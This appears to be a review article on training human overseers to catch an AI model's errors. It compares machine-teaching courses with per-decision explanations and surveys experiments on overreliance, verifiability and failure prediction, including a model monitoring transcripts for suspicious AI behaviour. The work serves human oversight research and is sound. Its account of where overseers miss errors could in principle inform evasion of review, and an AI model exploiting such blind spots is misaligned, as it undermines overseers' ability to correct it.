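# Teaching human overseers to recognise a model's errors: training in advance compared with explanations at the moment of decision

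## What is machine teaching, and what would an overseer be taught?

In practice, human oversight of an AI system means that a person, the overseer, reviews the system's output and accepts, corrects or rejects it. The overseer might be a clinician checking a computer's reading of a scan or a moderator checking a filter's decision on a post. Overseers usually get help one case at a time from real-time explanations, in which the software highlights the words or the part of the image that most influenced its answer, or displays a written reason beside it. The alternative is to train overseers before they start work, with a short course of worked cases that shows how the system behaves and where it goes wrong. Researchers call this course onboarding, a tutorial or a training phase.

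The idea draws on machine teaching, a branch of computer science that studies how to choose examples. Ordinary machine learning starts from data and searches for a model, a rule that turns inputs into answers, whereas in machine teaching the teacher already has the rule and searches for data that will teach it. *Machine Teaching* (Zhu, 2015) defined the problem as finding the best training set for a given learning algorithm and target. "Best" usually means smallest, and the chosen examples are called the teaching set.

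A teacher who already knows a rule may still have to teach it through examples. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a geologist who can tell igneous rock from sedimentary and metamorphic rock but cannot transfer that ability directly into a student's head. The geologist can only choose which rocks to show the student. An AI developer teaching an overseer is in much the same position, with thousands of past cases to choose from and perhaps half an hour of the overseer's attention.

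### A threshold on a line

The standard illustration uses items spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1. Items at or above some threshold belong to a category, and the rest do not. The student must find the threshold to within 0.001.

A student who receives random labelled items can locate the threshold only to within the gap between the nearest items on either side of it. With n items that gap is typically about 1/n, so the student needs around 1,000 of them. A student who can choose which items to have labelled needs only about ten, because asking about the midpoint halves the remaining range each time, and ten halvings narrow it to 1/1,024. A teacher who knows that the threshold is at 0.3 can show just two items, one at 0.2995 labelled "out" and one at 0.3005 labelled "in", and any threshold that fits both lies between them. Two examples would also be enough for a precision of one in a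 million, where the random student would need about a million items and the student who chooses items about 20.

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, turned this kind of count into a general measure called the teaching dimension. For each rule the student might entertain, they take the smallest number of labelled examples that eliminates all its rivals. The teaching dimension is the largest of these numbers. The examples must work for any student who keeps only the rules that fit them, which stops teacher and student from agreeing on a code beforehand, such as the fifth item standing for the fifth rule.

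A simple-looking set of rules can take many examples to teach. Goldman and Kearns consider a set with one rule that answers "yes" to every item and, for each item, a rival rule that answers "yes" to everything except that item. The teacher can teach any of the rivals with a single example, by showing its exception. To teach the rule without exceptions, the teacher must show every item, because any item left out could be an exception. The same applies to an overseer who believes that a model fails on at most one of 100 kinds of case. The overseer can identify that kind from one example of an error, but proving by example that the model never fails would take examples of all 100 kinds.

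### What the teacher must know about the learner

Zhu and colleagues write the teacher's problem as a trade-off. The teacher picks a teaching set D so as to make the following sum as small as possible:

risk(A(D)) + η × cost(D)

Here A is the student's way of learning and A(D) is what the student believes after the lesson. The risk measures how far that belief is from the target, the cost measures the number of examples or the effort they require, and η sets how much weight the cost gets. The whole calculation depends on A, so a teacher who is mistaken about A designs the wrong lesson.

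In a simple example, the target is a straight line through the origin with slope 1. A student who fits the data exactly learns it from one point on the line, say (1, 1). Other students pull every estimate towards zero, which statisticians call ridge regression. With a pull of strength 1, such a student learns a slope of 1/2 from (1, 1). The teacher can compensate by showing (1, 2) instead, which produces the right slope. But if the pull actually has strength 2, the same point produces a slope of 2/3.

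A teacher has only an approximate theory of how people learn, but Zhu expected a "good enough" one to suffice. Theories borrowed from computers fail first on memory. *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners* (Patil, Zhu and colleagues, 2014) had 600 online participants learn to sort horizontal lines into two categories by length, from 20 practice lines. For a learner with perfect recall, no lesson for this threshold problem is better than a set of lines crowded against the category boundary. Yet people who received that set did worse on the test than people who received random lines. Poor eyesight doesn't explain the result, since 97% of all participants could tell which of the two near-boundary lines was longer. Lines far from the boundary worked better, as the researchers' model of a forgetful learner had predicted. A person who judges a new line by recalling a few old ones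 easily mixes up near-identical lines from opposite categories. Zhu puts test accuracy at 72.5% after the lesson built for forgetful learners and 69.8% after random examples, a gain of 2.7 percentage points.

Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues (2014), in *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify*, found something similar with pictures of woodpeckers, butterflies and moths, and invented insects. Lessons designed for a perfect learner began with hard borderline cases, while lessons that allowed for a learner's mistakes began with easy ones. Online workers made fewer mistakes after the second kind. For woodpeckers, the difference between the two kinds was clear (p = 0.002), but the better kind's advantage over random examples was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.07).

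The gain from choosing examples well can be larger when the material is unfamiliar. In *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018) taught online workers to sort retinal scans into normal, swollen and fluid-filled. Each worker studied 20 scans and then classified 20 new ones without feedback; guessing would give 33%. Workers who studied random scans with the correct label averaged 51%. Highlighting the informative part of each random scan raised the average to 63%. Workers who studied scans chosen by an algorithm averaged 65% without highlights and 72% with them. Each group had about 40 people, so these figures are rough.

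The same method failed on handwritten Chinese characters. Workers taught with highlighted examples chosen by the algorithm scored 46%, while those taught with random labelled examples scored 47%. The algorithm had used a neural network's internal features to judge which characters look alike. After Mac Aodha and colleagues rebuilt the lesson using similarity judgements collected from people and rated the clarity of the highlights by hand, the score rose to 65%.

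Overseers also have beliefs about the AI before training starts. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) describes an overseer's mental model, their beliefs about what the AI does well and badly, as a rule for when to rely on it. The overseer starts with a habit, such as trusting the AI whenever the case looks hard. A training example replaces the habit only for cases that the overseer regards as similar to it, and the overseer follows the habit in all other cases. On this account, even a perfectly remembered lesson can fail, because it may omit the cases where the habit misleads, or the overseer may apply it too narrowly or too widely.

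### Task patterns and failure patterns

The experiments with lines, insects and scans taught people a category. An overseer has to judge a model, and a course for overseers could teach either task patterns or failure patterns. A task pattern is a regularity in the data that the model uses to reach its answers. A failure pattern is a describable kind of case on which the model is often wrong. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the true boundary between categories, the boundary that the model draws, and the model's error, which is the region between the two. Task patterns describe the model's boundary, and failure patterns describe the region of error.

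Suppose items lie on a line from 0 to 1, the true threshold is 0.6, and the model's threshold is 0.5. The model is then wrong on everything between 0.5 and 0.6. Two examples, one on each side of 0.5, teach an overseer the model's rule almost perfectly. The overseer will then agree with the model nearly everywhere, including between 0.5 and 0.6, and will catch almost none of its errors. To catch them, the overseer has to learn the interval where the model is wrong. That takes a pair of examples at each end of the interval, labelled by whether the model was right rather than by the item's category.

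Real courses can leave out the model's errors. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) gave people tutorials drawn from a model that detects fake hotel reviews. The model happened to have classified all ten of the tutorial examples correctly, so participants could learn its patterns but saw none of its errors.

A task pattern can still help an overseer catch errors if they understand why it holds. The model in that study treats the word "Chicago" as a sign that a review of a Chicago hotel is fake, probably because people who invent a stay tend to name the city, while real guests name particular places. An overseer who understands this can work out when the word is misleading, as in Lai and colleagues' example of a New York hotel review that mentions Chicago as a comparison. An overseer who has only memorised the word would make the same mistake as the model. Chen and colleagues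 prove more generally that explanations derived from a model can improve a person's understanding of the model's decision boundary, but cannot improve their understanding of its errors without some assumption about what they already know of the task.

How much the overseer already knows depends on the kind of model. Lai and colleagues distinguish models that emulate from models that discover. An emulating model learns from labels that people supplied, as in recognising objects in photographs, and human judgement is the standard of correctness. An overseer can therefore see without training that the label "cat" is wrong for a photograph of a dog. A discovering model learns from outcomes, such as whether a defendant on bail committed a crime or whether the writer of a review had stayed at the hotel. It can pick up patterns that people have never noticed or that run against their intuition,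 and it may well be more accurate than they are. The overseer cannot check its answers by looking at them, because an error and a correct but surprising answer look the same.

Lai and colleagues treat emulation and discovery tasks as ends of a continuum. A task in which a model emulates experts is a discovery task for a novice, as the retina scans would have been for online workers. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of experiments, calls it unclear whether results from emulation tasks carry over to discovery tasks. Training has the most to offer in discovery tasks, where the overseer's own judgement is least useful, but it is also harder there because the overseer has little existing knowledge to relate the lesson to.

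### How to tell whether training worked

Suppose a model answers 100 four-option multiple-choice questions and gets 80 right. The overseer first judges whether each answer is right. This task, called failure prediction, has two components. Sensitivity here means the share of the model's correct answers that the overseer judges to be correct, and specificity means the share of its errors that the overseer judges to be errors. The overseer then keeps the answers that seem right and replaces the rest. Team accuracy is the share of final answers that are right, and overreliance is accepting the model's wrong answers.

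The table compares a hypothetical overseer before and after a course. When the overseer rejects an answer, they guess among the other three options, so a third of the errors they catch are corrected.

| | Always accept | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers kept (of 80) | 80 | 76 | 72 |
| Errors caught (of 20) | 0 | 3 | 15 |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 95% | 90% |
| Specificity | 0% | 15% | 75% |
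| Failure predictions that are right | 80% | 79% | 87% |
| Errors accepted (overreliance) | 20 | 17 | 5 |
| Team accuracy | 80% | 77% | 77% |

The course succeeds by most of these measures. The overseer catches five times as many errors as before, and overreliance drops from 17 cases to 5. But team accuracy does not change, because the trained overseer rejects eight correct answers, up from four, and corrects only five of the 15 errors caught. Chen and colleagues point out that when a question has only two possible answers, knowing that the model is wrong reveals the right one. In that case, team accuracy would rise from 79% to 87%, the same rise as in failure prediction accuracy.

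The trained overseer in the table would do better to accept every answer the model gives, which yields 80%. This person rejects 23 answers, eight of which were right, and only five of the replacements are right. Mozannar and colleagues accordingly define the ideal decision as relying on the model whenever the overseer's expected error is at least as large as the model's, even on a case that looks doubtful. Good failure prediction is more useful if someone better informed can take over the doubtful cases. If the overseer passed all rejected answers to an expert who always got them right, the share of right answers would be 83% before the course and 95% after it, but referrals would rise from seven to 23.

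The "Always accept" column is the baseline for oversight. Accepting every output takes no human time, and an overseer who scores below this baseline makes the output worse on average. Many experiments compare trained people with untrained people, but the trained group can score higher while both groups stay below the model. Chen and colleagues use the term complementary performance only for a team that beats both the model alone and the person alone. This standard is hard to meet. In the first hotel-review experiment, participants judged the reviews without the model's help, and 2 of 480 did better than the model on the same reviews. With colour-coded highlights after a tutorial, 26 of 320 did.

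The baseline also rises as the model improves. If the same 20 errors were spread over 400 two-answer questions, the model would be right 95% of the time. An overseer with the same trained skill as in the table would still catch 15 errors but would now discard 38 correct answers, so team accuracy would be 89%, below the model's 95%.

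## Why do explanations shown with each decision miss errors?

An overseer without training has to judge whether the model's answer is right from what the software displays beside each case. The display usually highlights the features that influenced the answer, gives a confidence score showing how strongly the model favours it, or provides written reasons supporting it.

To catch an error from highlights, the overseer must notice that the highlighted parts don't support the answer, or that a part that isn't highlighted matters more. This can be easy, as when a lung-cancer program highlights a spot outside the lung (Fok and Weld, 2023, *In Search of Verifiability*). It is harder when the highlighted word in a hotel review is "Chicago", because the overseer must already know why the model relies on that word.

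A confidence score is the model's estimate of the chance that its answer is right. It helps only if wrong answers tend to get lower scores than right ones, and the overseer can't learn whether they do from the score itself. Even when a score of 80% is accurate, one in five answers with that score is wrong, and the score doesn't show which.

To check a written explanation, the overseer must verify the facts, confirm that the conclusion follows, and think of what the explanation leaves out. The explanation may also have little to do with the computation that produced the answer, so a convincing explanation is weak evidence that the model reached its answer soundly.

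### Experiments without a training phase

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) tested several displays with people judging whether hotel reviews were genuine. Half of the reviews were genuine and half were written to deceive. The model, which only added up weights for individual words, classified 87% of the test reviews correctly. Eighty online workers used each display, and each worker judged 20 reviews after seeing three worked examples.

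| Shown with each review | Share of reviews judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Model's label | 61.9% |
| Label and two similar past reviews | 69.7% |
| Label and highlights | 72.5% |
| Label and a statement that the model is 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| Model alone | 87.0% |

Highlights added more than ten percentage points to the accuracy of people who saw the model's label. But they also made people follow the label more often, which by itself improves accuracy on this task. The highlights group followed the label 78.7% of the time. Combined with the group's accuracy, that figure implies that people accepted about 79% of the model's correct labels and about 74% of its wrong ones. Lai and Tan found no significant difference between those two rates in this group, so the highlights barely helped people tell correct labels from wrong ones.

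When participants saw highlights without the label, their accuracy rose only slightly. Lai and Tan suspected that even this gain came from the worked examples, one of which was a fake review with many highlighted uses of "my". One participant described looking for the same pattern afterwards. Lai and Tan suggested tutorials as a remedy, and Lai later built some with colleagues.

When a model is far more accurate than its overseers, they have few errors to catch and can do well by agreeing with it. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) therefore used tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate. The study recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from the US law-school admission test. The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law-school questions. On the reviews,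 people earned an extra bonus for scoring above 90%, a score they could not reach by copying the model.

People judging beer reviews on their own scored 82%. When they saw the model's answer and its confidence score, they reached 89%, which was better than people or the model alone. Adding highlights left them at 88%, and explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either. On beer reviews and law-school questions, the average hid two opposite effects, because explaining the model's answer raised people's accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong. The model was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews, so a gain of one point on those would cancel a loss of about five points on the eight errors. On book reviews, however, highlights improved accuracy on the model's errors by 5%. Most people could recognise those errors unaided, which may be why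 the highlights did no harm.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, the difference in standard deviations) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference.

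The relative skill of people and the AI mattered much more. Compared with whichever of the two did better alone, teams did better when people were more accurate than the AI (g = 0.46) and worse when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54). One experiment in the collection produced both outcomes with models that were right 73% of the time. On bird photographs, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the model. On spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the model, which was below the model's own 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

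The same researchers later studied generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and read 420 papers. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.35). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). That comparison was exploratory, and it doesn't show that people caught more errors, because people also improve on their unaided scores by agreeing more often with a stronger model.

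### Plausible reasons and missing track records

A model can be wrong for a reason that looks good. In an example from Fok and Weld, a model classifies a film review as positive and highlights the writer's praise for the special effects and the theme. But the review ends by calling the film terrible, so an overseer who reads only the highlights will wrongly agree with the model. An overseer can also reject a correct answer because the reason for it looks poor.

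People also give some weight to an explanation regardless of its content. When Lai and Tan highlighted words at random, participants still followed the model's label more often than with no highlights. Better-written explanations don't solve the problem. For the law-school questions, Bansal and colleagues used expert explanations from a preparation book and wrote a supporting argument for every wrong option, so participants saw a competent argument for the model's answer even when it was wrong.

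As a remedy, Bansal and colleagues also explained the model's second-choice answer whenever its confidence was low. People then agreed less with the model's uncertain answers, but their final accuracy did not significantly improve. To benefit from doubting an answer, they would have had to find the right one themselves, and they would still have missed errors that the model made with high confidence.

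Explanations of single cases also omit the model's track record. Suppose a model errs on 2% of plain reviews and 30% of sarcastic ones. The words it highlights may look equally reasonable in both, and an overseer who sees one review at a time, with no record of the model's past errors on sarcasm, has no reason to read the sarcastic ones more carefully.

A confidence score comes closest to filling this gap. In the review tasks of Bansal and colleagues, seven of the model's eight errors were among the 25 of 50 reviews on which it was least confident. An overseer short of time would do well to check those 25 first, though the model got 18 of them right.

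Confidence scores can also completely fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, judge whether AI assistants in recorded conversations were behaving suspiciously. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one only about half the time, which is no better than chance. In one set of transcripts, the model was wrong about 40% of the time while its confidence stayed high.

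Telling people how accurate the model is overall does not make up for this. Lai and Tan told some participants that the model was about 50% accurate, which is chance level for a two-way choice. Those participants followed it more than participants told nothing about its accuracy. The effect disappeared when they added that the model was right 5 times out of 10. General warnings are also weak. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review an experiment in which medical students used ChatGPT for diagnosis. A notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how the students responded to its advice.

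### The effort of checking

Even an explanation that contains a clue to the error doesn't help if the overseer doesn't examine it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice people make by weighing effort against reward. The overseer can do the task alone, check the model's answer, or accept it, which takes no effort. If checking an explanation is about as much work as doing the task, the explanation doesn't reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues think this was the case in many earlier experiments. For instance, checking a written reason for a reading-comprehension answer means going back to the passage.

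They tested this account in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In easy mazes, people who saw the AI's answer with an explanation accepted its errors as often as people who saw only the answer, as in earlier research. In harder mazes, the explanation reduced overreliance because checking it was much less work than solving the maze. Explanations that were easier to read reduced overreliance further. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned more money for a correct one. In the last study, participants put a higher cash value on explanations that were easy to follow or came with hard mazes.

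These results show that explanations can reduce overreliance. It is less clear how far this extends to other tasks, because a maze solution is unusually easy to check.

### The argument from verifiability

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. They base this argument on mazes, where finding a way through may take a long search but anyone can follow a drawn path in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. They compare this with NP-complete problems in computer science, for which finding a solution can take exponentially long but checking a proposed one is quick.

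On this view, the format of an explanation matters little. If someone asks where Einstein was born and a program highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia, that sentence is enough to answer the question. A highlighted sentence in a film review doesn't establish the reviewer's overall opinion, because the rest of the review may contradict it. The explanation also doesn't have to reflect how the program found its answer, since a drawn path is just as easy to check if the program found it by luck.

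A small change in the question can make an explanation nearly useless. If the task is to say which of three exits is nearest, drawing the path to the recommended exit hardly helps, because the person still has to work out the distance to the other two. Fok and Weld predict that people would benefit if the program drew the shortest path to all three. Even in the original task, checking the path can confirm an answer but can't rule one out, because another path may exist when the one shown runs through a wall.

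Some answers can't be verified when the decision is made. Whether a defendant will reoffend depends partly on later events, which no explanation of a risk score can reveal. Verifying an answer also requires knowledge of the task. A person who doesn't know what a tumour looks like gains little from a highlighted patch on a scan.

Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 comparisons from earlier studies. They judged that the explanations in 24 of them did not allow verification. In 21 of those 24, the team of person and model did not outperform its better member working alone. In the other three it did, but so did teams that saw only the model's answers and confidence scores. In all five comparisons with verifiable explanations, the team outperformed both members. This is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves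 after the results were known. The maze experiments are better evidence, because Vasconcelos and colleagues varied how hard the explanations were to check.

*A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020) provides a partial counterexample. In its experiment, 90 people predicted whether a system would correctly answer questions about photographs. They saw the photograph and the question but not the system's answer, so they had nothing to verify. Some also saw explanations, such as a map of the image regions that most influenced the answer. Over 10,513 trials, people with explanations made better predictions, and the improvement was statistically significant only on questions the system got wrong (p < 0.0001).

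Participants had two advantages in this task. The photographs showed everyday scenes, so an ordinary person could see when a map for "What is the man doing?" had missed the man. Fok and Weld acknowledge that explanations can expose obvious faults like this. Participants also learned the correct answer after every trial, so they got practice as well as explanations. The explanations could still mislead them. When the system was wrong, participants who rated an explanation as more helpful made worse predictions.

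### Explanations from language models

Language models can write a fluent reason for almost any answer, right or wrong. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, reviewed by Blanchard and colleagues, when answers came with explanations, users thought the answers were better, asked fewer follow-up questions and relied more on wrong answers. They relied less on wrong answers when the text had links to sources or visible inconsistencies. The result for sources fits the argument from verifiability, since a source gives the reader something outside the model to check the answer against.

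Asking the model for more detail is a poor substitute for checking an outside source. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted plausible errors in a model's replies and recorded how 77 people used them for a quiz, an article summary and a travel plan. The people who let the most errors through tended to skip the task instructions and paste in whole passages. Some of them hesitated over a false statement and questioned the model about it, but then accepted it.

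Xu and colleagues tested whether seeing an alternative would make people more critical. They gave 46 people the two answers that GPT-5-mini ranked most likely, each with a brief explanation. They selected the questions on which the model was least confident, which ranged from general knowledge and long documents to the suspicious conversations described above. Other participants had answered the same questions without help. The table shows how often people were right on the 122 questions in the test set.

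| | Without the model's answers | With its top two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| Model wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% |

The help raised scores by 17.4 points when the model's own final answer was right (p = 0.006). When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). Overall, assisted participants scored 38.3% on these questions, barely more than the model's 37.7%. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. They tended to settle on the first of the two answers, even when the second was correct. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion found the right answer only 29% of the time.

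The help may still have been moderately useful against errors, since the 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from −2.2 to 12.7 points. The experiment also had no group that saw the two answers without explanations, so we don't know how much the explanations themselves contributed. Its participants were not experts in the subjects they were judging.

Looking at individual questions, Xu and colleagues found that the suggestions helped most where they made checking easier, for example by pointing to one hypothesis in a long text. On tedious questions, people relied on wrong suggestions instead of doing the careful reading that would have exposed them.

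Fok and Weld limit their argument to explanations of a single decision, and they describe another way to catch errors. Experienced photographers know that a camera's automatic exposure often goes wrong in snow, so they override it in snowy scenes. They don't need an explanation of the setting the camera chose for a particular picture, because they have already learned the failure pattern.

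## Can people learn to predict when a model will fail?

Photographers learn when automatic exposure fails by taking many pictures. A course for overseers would have to teach the same kind of knowledge about a model much faster. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) tested whether 50 practice cases with a model made people better at predicting its behaviour, and whether explanations helped.

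The model did visual question answering (VQA), which meant picking one of 1,000 possible answers to a typed question about a photograph. Some of the 280 online workers used the photograph and question to predict whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. Workers did not see the model's answer before making a prediction, because they could have checked it immediately against the photograph.

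Each worker saw 100 photographs paired with a single question, such as "What room is this?" or "How many people are there?" The first 50 were practice and the other 50 were the test. After each practice photograph, workers who got feedback learned whether the model had been right, or what it had answered. Workers without feedback never learned how the model had done.

| | Failure prediction | Exact answer |
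|---|---|---|
| Same guess every time | 58.3% | 31.4% |
| People without feedback | 62.7% | 21.3% |
| People with feedback during practice | 75.8% | 51.1% |

The top row shows the accuracy of assuming that the model is always right, for failure prediction, or that it always gives its most common answer to the question, for exact answers. People without feedback did only slightly better than this at predicting failures, and worse at predicting exact answers. Feedback raised accuracy by 13 percentage points for failures and 30 for exact answers. The trained group predicted 51% of exact answers correctly, well above the 31% they could have reached by always guessing the model's most common answer, so they had also learned which photographs lead to which answer.

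### What people picked up

The model's answers followed simple patterns. It usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?", whatever the photograph showed. Asked "What time is it?", it tended to say "daytime" or something similar rather than a clock time, and one worker noticed that pictures of food produced "noon" or "morning". It counted people badly because it relied on the general layout of the scene. When asked about the colour of an object, it often named the dominant colour of the whole picture. In the exact-answer task, most photographs were unrelated to the question, and the model would name a colour for an umbrella even when the photograph didn't contain one.

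Some of these habits are the kind of failure pattern an overseer needs to know. One worker concluded that the model could count a few people but not a crowd. Others guessed, for example, that the model recognised an animal when its face was visible, but said they weren't sure.

An earlier report on the project, *It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017), describes a lesson meant to make the model's habits obvious. People saw groups of 4 to 16 photographs to which the model had given the same answer, and guessed that answer. They did better during practice than people who saw one photograph at a time (69% against 49%), but worse on the test, which used single photographs (42% against 51%). The groups made it easy to spot what the photographs had in common, but gave no practice in judging a photograph on its own.

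### Why the explanations added nothing

Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried three kinds of explanation. Bars showed the model's confidence in its five most likely answers, without naming them. Attention maps marked the parts of the photograph and the words of the question to which the model gave most weight. Grad-CAM used the network's internal signals to identify the regions that most influenced its top answer. Some people saw an explanation during both practice and test, with feedback. Others saw one only during practice with feedback, or only during the test with no prior feedback. Explanations made no statistically significant difference in any of these arrangements.

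The confidence bars probably left out most of the information useful for predicting failure. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also trained computer programs to predict failures, using tens of thousands of examples. A program given the five scores shown in the bars was right 61% of the time, hardly better than always guessing "correct". A program given the scores for all 1,000 answers was right 81% of the time.

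Grad-CAM maps, by contrast, contained a usable signal, but people didn't find it in 50 examples. A program that used the question and the map reached 73%, compared with 65% for one that used the question and a general description of the image. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns that didn't exist in the explanations. One worker complained that the model could look at the right spot and still get the answer wrong.

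Later experiments on image questions found mixed results for attention maps. In *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA* (2020), participants who saw attention maps were more accurate at ranking four types of question by how well the model handled them, and they improved faster. But in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021), attention maps did not help people predict whether the model would answer a particular question correctly. The maps misled them when the model attended to a relevant region but still answered wrongly. The researchers proposed adding a second map showing the regions that lead the model to make errors. The two results are compatible if attention maps help people learn what a model is generally good at more than they help them predict individual answers.

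### How far the result reaches

The evidence for practice is limited because the experiment divided its 280 workers among many conditions. The scores with and without feedback also appear in the 2017 report, where they come from 28 people, 14 for each task. A gain of 30 points is large enough to detect in groups of that size, but a benefit of a few points from explanations could easily have gone unnoticed.

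Part of the 13-point gain may also have come from workers learning whether the model was usually right on their question, rather than learning to recognise individual failures. Each worker saw one question 100 times, so feedback quickly revealed this. Someone who learned that the model usually got the time wrong could score well by always predicting an error, without looking at the photographs. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report how accurate guesses based on the question alone are for predicting exact answers, but not for predicting failures. They also don't report sensitivity and specificity separately, so it isn't clear how many more errors the trained group caught.

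An overseer would rarely see the same question 100 times in a row, and mixed questions would make the model's habits harder to spot. This model's habits were also unusually easy to learn. It answered only 62% of questions correctly on the standard test, where people scored 83%, and many of its mistakes came from crude shortcuts. The 2017 report mentions informal trials in which people's skill at predicting one VQA model carried over to another, but gives no figures.

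Nobody in the experiment used their predictions to accept or correct an answer. Chandrasekaran and colleagues left to future work the question of whether better failure prediction improves the results of a person and a model working together.

### Expecting the model to judge as people do

People bring expectations to a new model. In the 2017 study, 88 workers with no training predicted that the VQA model would be right on 75% of questions, but it was right on 62% of them. The workers' predictions were correct 60% of the time. Together, these figures imply that they correctly predicted about 79% of the model's right answers (sensitivity) and about 30% of its errors (specificity).

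In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) explain this pattern by proposing that people predict an AI's answer by working out their own and assuming the AI will agree, which they call belief projection. Someone who always did this and always knew the right answer would predict every correct answer and miss every error. Belief projection should therefore do the most harm on easy cases, where people are surest of their own answers. As this predicts, Yang and colleagues found that the more familiar the categories were in an image-labelling task, the better people predicted the model's correct answers and the worse they predicted its errors.

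In *Human control redressed*, Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) had 119 students play 30 rounds of a spacecraft-landing game, then watch the first part of recorded landings and predict how they would end. The students correctly predicted 66% of a human pilot's failures but only 54% of an AI's, and they didn't realise that they were worse at judging the AI. The AI flew in an unfamiliar way, often coming down outside the landing area and sliding into it, and playing the game had evidently not prepared the students for that. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found that when people predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf, their average predictions were closer to other people's choices than to GPT-4o's.

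### Bayesian Teaching

Yang and colleagues tried to counter belief projection with examples chosen by a method called Bayesian Teaching. It starts from a simulated learner, a computer model of how a person would interpret examples, and looks for the examples that would lead this learner to the AI's answer. In symbols:

P(τ | y\*, d\*) ∝ f(y\* | d\*, τ)

Here d\* is the picture in question, y\* is the label the AI gave it, and τ is a set of example pictures. The right-hand side is the probability that the simulated learner, after seeing the examples, gives the picture the same label as the AI, whether or not that label is correct. The chance of selecting a set of examples is proportional to that probability.

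Suppose the picture shows a barn and the AI has labelled it "flagpole". The teacher needs two example flagpoles and two example barns. The simulated learner measures how well the picture fits each pair, then divides the flagpole fit by the sum of the two fits to get the probability of "flagpole". If the fit is 0.09 with the flagpoles and 0.01 with the barns, the probability is 0.09/0.10, or 90%. If the teacher swaps in barns that look more like the picture, with a fit of 0.06, the probability drops to 0.09/0.15, or 60%. Yang and colleagues called a set of examples helpful if the probability was above 80%, so only the first set would qualify. They searched about a million combinations for each picture.

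Yang and colleagues simulated the learner with a version of the image classifier whose answers the examples were meant to explain. They justified this by noting that the classifier had learned from human labels and predicts them well. They also applied the same principle to pixels to produce saliency maps, which show the parts of a picture that most supported the AI's label.

In the experiment, 631 people each saw 150 pictures with two possible labels and predicted which one the AI had chosen. The AI was wrong on 100 of the 150. The main comparison was between 76 people who saw only the picture and the labels and 66 who also saw helpful examples and saliency maps.

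| | No explanation | Examples and maps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers predicted (sensitivity) | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Errors predicted (specificity) | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| All predictions that were right | 49.8% | 55.0% |

People with explanations predicted 44 of the 100 errors, about 11 more than people without them, but guessing at random between the two labels would have caught about 50. Some of the improvement came from people doubting the AI more in general, even when it was right. Without explanations, people predicted an error for 15% of the pictures the AI had labelled correctly and 33% of those it had labelled wrongly. With explanations, the figures were 21% and 44%, so the gap grew only from 18 points to 23.

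If the same rates applied elsewhere, the explanations would make people's predictions more accurate overall only for an AI that was wrong more than about 36% of the time. If the AI was wrong 20% of the time, the explanations would lower the accuracy of people's predictions from 75% to 72%.

When Yang and colleagues analysed the saliency maps and the examples separately, they found that the maps made people's predictions more accurate when the AI was wrong and less accurate when it was right. Helpful examples did better than random ones when the AI was right, but made no significant difference when it was wrong (p = 0.08). One likely reason is that the simulated learner processed images as the AI did, so examples that would lead the learner to call a barn a flagpole may not persuade a person.

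The experiment also had no training phase. The examples appeared beside each picture, and participants never found out whether their predictions were right. Yang and colleagues used machine teaching to produce real-time explanations, so their results provide little evidence about what a course with feedback could achieve.

### What seeing errors teaches by itself

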